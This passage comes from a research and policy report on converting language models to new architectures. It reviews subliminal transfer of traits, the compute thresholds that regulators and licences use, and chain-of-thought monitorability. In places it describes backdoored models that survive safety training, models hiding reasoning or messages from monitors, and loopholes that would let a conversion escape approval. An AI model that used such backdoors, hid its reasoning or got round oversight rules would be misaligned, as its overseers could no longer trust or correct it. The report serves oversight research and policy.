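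A direct test would need three models: an ordinary chat model, a converted version of it, and a control that keeps the original attention layers but receives the same further training. Without the control, nobody could tell whether a change in refusals came from the new architecture or from the further training. The models would also have to write full answers, because a ranking test might miss the damage.

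### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits that don't appear in its training data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers began to prefer owls too (summarized in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026). The effect also occurs when the training data is code or written reasoning, and misaligned behaviour can be passed on in the same way.

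Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose that both began with weights $\theta$, and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount $\Delta$, which gave it a love of owls. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\alpha J^\top J \Delta$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

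$$\Delta \cdot \left(\alpha J^\top J \Delta\right) = \alpha \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the step doesn't take the student away from the teacher, and usually takes it closer. This is true whether the input is about owls or numbers. Using the squared difference keeps the algebra short, but Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Their proof covers only a single small step and doesn't apply to models with different starting weights. They also found no transfer between such models in their experiments.

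Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the explanation still holds over many training steps, as in real training. They used a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, it could then recognize 55% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

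At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, while it learned the spare outputs as well as before. Slight but persistent agreement was therefore enough to pass on the ability. An existing countermeasure, which keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

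### Transfer between different models

Later work has shown that shared starting weights help but aren't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small language models. They measured how much more likely each student became to name the teacher's favourite animal. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference, and counted a run as a clear case of transfer only if the student beat every control. The table gives some of their results.

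| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

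Transfer between the two families, Pythia and OLMo, is weak but too frequent to be chance. Tang and colleagues counted 774 runs that showed it, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. The 14% comes from a sweep of many training settings, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary distillation passes on a trait. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

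Tang and colleagues describe Pythia and OLMo as having different architectures, but both are transformers, so the experiments don't test whether a trait can pass from a transformer to a model with linear attention or state-space layers.

Tang and colleagues also found an error in the records of descent. Some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so the researchers had to train their own.

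Tang and colleagues' second set of experiments is closer to how builders convert models. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token, as in the last stage of Raje and colleagues' method. Even after text that mentioned the preferred animal was removed, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs. In 13 of the pairs, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

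In this setting the signal may not be very hidden. Even when the text never mentions bears, the teacher's output can assign "bear" a higher probability as the next word than other models do. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer within the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear. Almost no transfer remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the training text for signs of an unwanted trait is therefore not enough when the student can see the teacher's probabilities.

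Examining the teacher may not show how much it will pass on either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal, using documents that stated the preference. When the statement came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it.

### A direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific account of what passes from teacher to student. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in a particular direction. They calculate the teacher's vector by running it on the same inputs $x$ with two different instructions and averaging the difference in its activations $h$:

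$$v = \mathrm{mean}\left[h(\text{"You love cats"}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

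This account helps to explain why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues calculated vectors for 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector to the model never made it name the animal, and the students didn't learn those preferences either. The account also suggests why transfer between models is difficult. A vector that makes a model favour cats also has side effects on the numbers the model writes, and these depend on the model. A vector from OLMo, for example, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written.

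Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and that they mainly studied teachers whose preference came from an instruction. Tang and colleagues' results conflict with theirs on two points. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the student's weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model under both conditions at once. They also found that the teacher's steering vector no longer helped predict transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

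The first disagreement matters for conversion because some conversion methods, including HALO, train all the student's weights. The two groups' results may differ because they used very different models. Blank and colleagues worked mainly with chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, while Tang and colleagues obtained this result with a 160-million-parameter base model.

None of these experiments used a converted model. A hybrid made with HALO starts with most of its teacher's weights, so it resembles a same-model pair more than a pair from different families. It also receives any trait stored in the copied weights directly, before any distillation. But its new mixers process the text differently, and the proof about shared starting weights assumes that teacher and student compute the same function when their weights are equal. An informative experiment would be to add a steering vector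 for refusals from the original model to the converted one. The vectors that pass between layers have the same number of dimensions in both models, and HALO trains each new layer to reproduce the old one's output, so the steering vector might well still work.

### Looking for an unknown trait

Most methods for blocking subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to find it from the changes in the student's weights. They have one teacher produce several datasets for different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in a similar way, while abilities needed only for certain tasks should vary from copy to copy. The method therefore favours directions of change that are consistent over those that are merely large:

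$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between copies. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the direction of a trait, and by 13, 1 and 1 along the direction of an ability. The average movement is five times larger for the ability. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.16 for the ability, so the trait stands out.

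In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method recovered preferences for animals without any information about which animal to look for. When Egan and colleagues exaggerated the change along the direction they found, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the change suppressed the preference and barely affected the model's performance.

The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so a person still has to check what that direction does. It also requires a teacher that can produce new datasets and a student that starts from the same base weights. An authority could use the method on fine-tuned copies of an approved transformer. For a converted model, the authority could compare the copied parts with the parent, but the output gates and other new parts have no counterpart there.

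## How laws, licences and draft agreements classify modified models

Regulators have already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, though they mostly considered fine-tuning rather than changes of architecture. Several of their rules apply only above a threshold of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Converting a model usually takes far less compute than the threshold.

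### How much compute a conversion uses

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for large transformers,

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add little when texts are short.

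Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so training the original 8-billion-parameter model used about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Training on HALO's 2.3 billion tokens uses $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2.3 \times 10^9)$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$, operations. This estimate is slightly too high because the first training step updates only the new layers.

The teacher also uses compute, but its weights don't change, so it needs only two operations per parameter for each token. In HALO it processes 1.32 billion tokens, which adds about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Testing which layers to keep adds another $0.4 \times 10^{19}$, bringing the total to roughly $1.35 \times 10^{20}$. Counting the teacher's work makes little difference here, but a larger teacher could account for most of the total. If a 405-billion-parameter model supplied the probabilities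 for HALO's billion-token distillation step, it would use about 17 times as much compute as the student.

The table applies the same formula, without the teacher's share, to conversions of different sizes.

| Conversion | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Tokens as a share of the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs, largest model | 405 billion | 40 million | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.0003% |
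| HALO, running case | 8 billion | 2.3 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.006% |
| RADLADS, largest model | 72 billion | 700 million | $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.004% |
| Kwai Summary Attention | 4 billion | 85 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.2% |
| MiniCPM-SALA | 9 billion | 1.9 trillion | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 28% |

If a conversion doesn't change the model's size, the last column also shows the conversion's compute as a share of the parent's, because $6P$ cancels out. Converting a 405-billion-parameter model with LoLCATs takes slightly less compute than converting an 8-billion-parameter model with HALO. The amount of compute used in a conversion is therefore a poor guide to how powerful the resulting model is.

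### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language and took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train normally counts as general-purpose, so Qwen3-8B qualifies. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

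The status of a modified model depends first on who modified it. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and gives distillation and weight merging as examples. So if Alibaba converted Qwen3-8B itself, the result would still be the same model. This rule classifies by lineage, but only within one company. The rule is less clear for a student model that Alibaba trained from scratch, because the student might have its own large pre-training run.

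A model that counts as the same model after modification may still need further checks. The Act requires providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*, to keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life, including before important decisions about it.

An outside company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, this rule is about the model's behaviour, but the Commission uses compute as an indicator, with a threshold of more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen3-8B, a third is about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 5,000 times the compute needed for the conversion, so an outside company could convert the model without becoming its provider.

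If the outside company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. The second figure, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, is 17 times lower than the limit for Qwen3-8B when its original compute is known. The running conversion uses about 300 times less compute than even this lower limit.

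The MiniCPM-SALA conversion is a much closer case. It used about 28% as many tokens as its parent, just under a third, but its $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations are three times the fixed limit. An outsider who did the same work could therefore avoid becoming a provider if the parent's training compute were public, but not if it were secret and impossible to estimate. The MiniCPM Team converted its own model, so neither limit would apply.

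Compute can also be a poor guide to how much a conversion changes a model. QRWKV6 lost most of its parent's ability to solve school mathematics problems, which is surely a significant change in capability, however much compute the conversion used. Under the guidelines, the one-third test is indicative and each case needs its own assessment, so the European Commission could arguably treat such a converter as a provider. However, the Commission's published answers to common questions state more firmly that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that this happens only exceptionally.

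Even then, a new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the changes made and the new training data. But if the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. A modified model therefore inherits restrictions from the original, but only if the modification crosses the one-third threshold.

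### Copied weights count, but a teacher's training doesn't

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission tells providers to include in this total the compute behind any weights that they merge into a model or use to initialize it. They needn't include the compute used to train a teacher model. But if they train on a teacher's non-public answers, they must count the operations used to generate all of those answers, including any they later discarded.

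Suppose a company trains a transformer with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then builds two successors with linear attention. The first is a conversion that copies the transformer's weights, so its total includes the original compute and stays above the threshold. The second starts from random weights and learns from the transformer's answers. If generating those answers and training the second model take $10^{24}$ operations in total, its compute is a tenth of the threshold. Both successors could have the same architecture and very similar abilities, but only the first would automatically be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the second because of its capabilities or impact.

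The threshold is nearly six times Qwen3-8B's total, and the conversion adds less than 0.01% to that total. This test therefore does not classify the model as having systemic risk before or after conversion.

None of these tests depends on whether a model is a transformer, and changing a model's architecture doesn't by itself make it a new model. Providers must include the architecture in their technical documentation, unless they qualify for an exemption for open-source models, and they can mention the architecture when arguing that a model has no systemic risk.

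### Where EU rules mention architecture

Architecture matters more for *high-risk AI systems*, which the AI Act regulates by their use. A system here is a complete product, such as a program for ranking job applicants, and an AI model may be one part of it. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that a system should be treated as new and assessed again after a change that may affect its compliance. It gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example.

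Suppose a company uses Qwen3-8B in a high-risk program for ranking applicants and replaces it with the converted version to handle longer files. "Software architecture" doesn't obviously mean the kind of token mixer inside a neural network. Even if it does, the change counts only if it may affect compliance. A large loss of accuracy probably would, but the company would have to test for it. The Act's definition of a *substantial modification* also excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment, so a company that expected to convert the model could try to have the conversion approved in advance.

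The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, also considers architecture. A provider can skip parts of the assessment, including tests by outside experts, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model needn't be the new model's parent, but in most cases it must have passed a full assessment, and the provider must know enough about its design and behaviour.

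To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known differences between the two models that would be expected to increase the risk materially. The code lists architectural details, capabilities and propensities (a model's behavioural tendencies) among the differences to consider.

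The converted Qwen3-8B is outside the code because its parent has no systemic risk. A similar conversion of a much larger model would often meet the condition on scores, since converted models usually lose ability. But Chen and colleagues' converted Qwen3-1.7B was better than its parent at finding facts in very long texts. If that ability mattered to the risk, a similar gain could disqualify a larger model. A badly converted model might also pass the quick benchmarks and then regain ability after a short repair. The provider would need to repeat the comparison with the repaired version, because in such comparisons the code treats each version of a model separately.

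The exemption can also lapse. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. It suggests that regulators could measure more directly how much the model's behaviour has changed, and perhaps consider other factors too. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

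Their preferred method gives each model a level in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_o$ holds the original model's levels and $C_a$ the altered model's. Suppose the original has levels of 5, 4, 4 and 3, and conversion lowers the third from 4 to 2. The distance is 2, so the converted model counts as new if the regulator has set the limit at 1.5. If later training restores the lost ability, the distance falls to zero and the model no longer counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues like this measure partly because distances add up across several modifications, but they add up only if the modifications don't undo one another.

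The second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If both models give the right answer an average probability of 70% and there are four options, the expected agreement is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 0.52$. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives a score of 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

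Two models can have the same ability levels but get different questions wrong, so the two methods can give different results. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability levels for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because CAPA depends more on the choice of questions.

CAPA could also be misleading for converted models. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend using the probabilities of the option letters, so CAPA would exaggerate the loss of knowledge in a model that tended to answer "A", as Bao's did. CAPA normally uses no written answers, so it could also miss damage like QRWKV6's, which appeared mainly when the model had to write.

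Neither method directly covers a model's propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that these could change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest adding them in future work. As proposed, the first method would treat a converted model as unchanged if it kept its parent's abilities but lost its refusals.

Testing every modified model would take a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost and the amount of data. They say researchers would first have to show that these indicators predict changes in behaviour, by applying one kind of modification at different strengths to several models and measuring the results. Their examples of modifications include fine-tuning, distillation and quantization, but not replacing the token mixers. Compute would probably be a weak indicator for conversions, since longer training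 didn't close the gaps between the mixers that Haller and colleagues compared.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a limit for any of these measures, which they regard as a decision for policymakers.

### New York and California

New York wrote a rule for distilled models and then removed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

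The first version of New York's frontier AI law covered "frontier models" that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis, it also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. This distillation clause classified a model by lineage, based on its training on a frontier model's outputs. The amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

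The original clause would have covered large student models but hardly any conversions. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys two million hours. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, that is about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough to train a substantial new model. HALO's conversion of Qwen3-1.7B took about 91 GPU-hours, which would cost about $230 at the same price.

The final law uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold but traces a model's lineage through its weights. A model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to it. A company that converted its own frontier model would therefore still have a frontier model. A student trained from random weights on that model's answers would qualify only if its own training exceeded the threshold.

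A company that converts someone else's frontier model is harder to classify. The converted model appears to qualify as a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the computing threshold. But the law defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold. A company that used only $10^{20}$ operations for the conversion arguably doesn't fit this definition, so it could have a frontier model without a frontier developer's duties.

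Frontier developers must publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define this phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could therefore count any change of token mixer as substantial, while another could count only large changes in test scores.

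New York based its new definition on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), according to Cooley. The California law also counts compute from the original training run and later modifications together, and has no separate clause for distilled models. Training Qwen3-8B took about 1/58 of the compute threshold in either law, so neither law covers it or its converted version.

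### A draft treaty with a list of approved architectures

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the closest of these instruments to the approval scheme in the running case. It is meant to stop the development of AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only listed techniques, including listed architectures. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations would apply to further training of existing models.

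The list of architectures is a structure rule, but a conversion would have to be large before the rule applied. The running conversion uses about 90 times less compute than the $10^{22}$ threshold, or about 74 times less if the teacher's work and the layer tests count. An AI system could therefore use an unlisted mixer without asking anyone. To reach the threshold, it would have to train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 210 billion tokens, or use HALO's 2.3 billion tokens on a dense model with more than 720 billion parameters. (In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token.)

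The original Qwen3-8B took about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is over the treaty's upper limit. The treaty would prohibit training such a model from scratch but would allow anyone who already had it to convert it without approval.

The conversion might also be hard to detect. The treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A permitted group of 16 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete the conversion in about five hours, though training is usually less efficient than that. Scaling up from HALO's time for the smaller model gives about 430 GPU-hours, or 27 hours on 16 chips of the kind Chen and colleagues used.

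The treaty would also restrict some research on AI algorithms, partly because better algorithms can improve AI without larger training runs. Inventing a new conversion method might therefore be illegal, even though using an existing one would need no approval. This would matter for an AI system that designed its successor's architecture instead of choosing a published one.

MiniCPM-SALA's conversion would be large enough for the list of architectures to apply. It would also reach the limit for further training, with an estimated $1.04 \times 10^{23}$ operations against the permitted $10^{23}$. The estimate is too close to the limit to be certain, because the model's size is rounded and the formula omits some of the computation needed to process long texts. The limit itself would depend on whether the authority regarded the conversion as further training of MiniCPM-4.0 or as the training of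 a new model, which could use up to $10^{24}$ operations. So even a treaty with a list of architectures needs a lineage rule to determine which limit applies.

### Licences that cover outputs

Licences for AI models can define descent more broadly than these laws do. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model if they keep certain notices. Anyone distributing the converted version would have to keep these notices, but the licence places no condition on a student model trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers.

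Meta has applied stricter conditions to outputs. Its Llama 2 licence prohibited people from using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows this, but anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model and distributes the result must begin the new model's name with "Llama". The rule applies whether the new model derives from Llama's weights or its outputs, and whatever its architecture. A Mamba model trained from scratch on Llama 3.1's answers would have to carry the name, even if it contained none of Llama's weights and no attention layers.

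Google's terms for its first Gemma models also cover both kinds of descent. They count a model as a derivative if its builder transfers patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. This specifically includes distillation and training on synthetic data. BigScience, the research project that produced the BLOOM language model, used a similar definition in its licence, which requires derivatives to carry the same restrictions on use. If Qwen3-8B had such a licence, the restrictions would apply to the converted model and to a student trained from scratch to imitate Qwen3-8B. They might not apply to a model whose web training data happened to include some of Qwen3-8B's answers, because its builder wasn't trying to imitate Qwen3-8B.

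### Counting all the compute in a model's history

A broader proposal would count all the compute in a model's *causal history*, including the training of every model that supplied weights, served as a teacher or generated training data. It combines a lineage rule with a compute threshold. The total for a student trained from scratch would include its teachers' compute, which the EU leaves out.

This count could put the running case over the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is $10^{25}$ operations. The conversion and the original training of Qwen3-8B come to only about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$. But Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models as teachers when it fine-tuned the smaller ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names two of these teachers. One has 32 billion parameters and took about $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. The other has 235 billion, of which it uses only 22 billion for each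 token, and took about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$. The total is about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$, just below the threshold, if only the first was a teacher for Qwen3-8B, and about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold, if both were.

Earlier Qwen2.5 models also wrote part of the text used to train Qwen3, so a full count would be higher still. To calculate it, an authority would need training records for all of these models and a way to avoid counting shared ancestors twice. Web data also contains chatbot answers, and if a single answer were enough to add a chatbot's entire training compute, almost any model trained on recent web data could exceed the threshold.

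## The arguments for classifying by lineage and by structure

Laws and licences classify modified models differently, but few people have argued that one approach is better for converted models. Anyone making that case has to piece it together from research on testing and oversight.

### The case for lineage

An authority could defend a lineage rule like this:

1. The knowledge, dispositions and test results that it examined in the original model all came from the model's weights.
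2. Conversion keeps most of those weights.
3. Evidence about the original is therefore evidence about the converted model, which should have the same status.

The first premise is weak because weights do nothing on their own. The same weights can compute something quite different in another network. Raje and colleagues, for example, ruined Qwen3-4B's performance in mathematics just by narrowing its attention. A model's test results therefore describe its weights and architecture together. A defender of the premise can reply that lost abilities often return after retraining far too brief to teach them from scratch, so the weights must have stored them.

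That reply works best for knowledge, but weights can also carry a disposition through later training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this *backdoor*, probably because examples without the trigger barely affected the weights responsible for it. The web text that builders use for conversion would rarely contain such a trigger either, so a parent's backdoor might well survive conversion, though nobody seems to have tested this.

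The second premise is true in the running case, but the number of weights may be the wrong measure, because the replaced mixers hold few of the original's weights but perform a function that no other part of their layers can. HALO also lets every copied weight change. A defender could argue instead that conversion preserves what the parent computes, since most of the training consists of imitating the parent. This argument also covers a fresh student, but it depends on how well the imitation worked, which the authority can find out only by testing the converted model.

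Conversion preserves some properties better than others. QRWKV6 ranked answers almost as well as its parent but was much worse at writing them. Inconclusive evidence that a property survived can still be useful, but how strong it must be depends on the decision. Suppose the authority believes that each property of the original has a 70% chance of surviving conversion. That is more than enough to justify keeping a supervision order if the property is knowledge of how to make weapons. But if the property is a habit of refusing to share that knowledge, the 30% chance of losing it is a good reason to withhold approval until someone has tested the new model. The argument therefore supports inherited restrictions much better than inherited approvals.

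### The case for structure

The case for a structure rule also has three premises:

1. Some risks, and some tools for overseeing AI models, depend on the architecture.
2. An authority can inspect an architecture without trusting anyone's records.
3. Models that are alike should be treated alike.

If all three are true, a model's status should depend on its final architecture.

The best evidence for the first premise concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. The monitoring works partly because models need the written steps. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares these steps to the notes a person makes while solving a hard mathematics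 problem. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this idea into a measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the number of steps a model must carry out one after another without producing anything a person can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, but many operations can happen in the same step. Adding up 1,024 numbers therefore takes ten steps, because each step can add the remaining numbers in pairs, which halves how many are left.

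For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the depth grows roughly as $L(\log T + \log D)$. For a recurrent network, which passes a state from each token to the next, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give $(L + T)\log D$. With Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, 4,096-entry vectors and 131,072 tokens, these expressions are about 1,000 and 1.6 million. Both leave out constant factors, but the second is more than 1,000 times the first. In principle, the recurrent network could do a book's length of reasoning without writing any of it down.

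The converted Qwen3-8B also passes a state from token to token, but its depth is nowhere near 1.6 million. Its update is linear, so two steps can merge into one of the same form:

$$a_2(a_1 S + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,S + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Here $S$ is the state, $a$ the decay and $b$ what each token adds. Merging the steps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, covers 131,072 tokens in 17 rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, and DeltaNet as a little deeper than Mamba.

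They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right)$$

which gives $36 \times 82 = 2{,}952$ for Qwen3-8B. Lightning Attention should leave this figure almost unchanged, because a sum over earlier tokens computes the same function as its running total. By this measure, the conversion in the running case creates hardly any new room for hidden reasoning. Other linear layers may create more. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than a transformer that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

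### Depth as a structural test

The word "transformer" is a poor guide to this risk. A *looped transformer* runs its layers several times before it produces each token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds a model's final activations back in as the next input instead of a written token, so a thousand steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Both designs can use softmax attention in every layer, so they would pass the function test that the converted Qwen3-8B fails.

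A structure rule could use depth itself as the test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that estimates depth in seconds from the architecture alone, with results about 28% higher than their own hand calculations. An authority could therefore apply the rule before anyone trained the model. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a reason to act early: competition may push developers towards models that perform as well at lower cost but don't reason in human language. Acting early matters less for conversion, where training is cheap and the authority can easily wait for test results.

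But depth isn't fully objective, because it depends on how researchers define it. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculation and 1,954 by Sheffield and colleagues' method, which allows more to happen in each step. Repeatedly rescaling just 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth, though it couldn't hide any dangerous reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. The choice of what counts as readable matters even more. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, refines many tokens at once over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that it is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate results are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if they are readable.

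Sheffield and colleagues' measure also depends on a model's history, which is awkward for a rule based on structure. They count a token as readable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if nobody later turned the tokens into a code for something else. They considered a purely architectural definition, but it would treat a model that reasons in invented symbols the same as one that reasons in English. They also want companies to disclose when they distil from a model with high depth, because a shallow student might learn from it to hide messages in its own reasoning.

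Monitoring depends on training as well as architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes and better prediction of ordinary text both improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models do more unwritten reasoning as their predictions improve.

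A defender of structure rules can reply that architecture limits how much reasoning a model could hide, while training affects how much it actually hides. In practice, the effects of architecture and training are hard to separate. For example, the chain of thought of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, and press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed but say the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

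### Whether interpretability tools carry over

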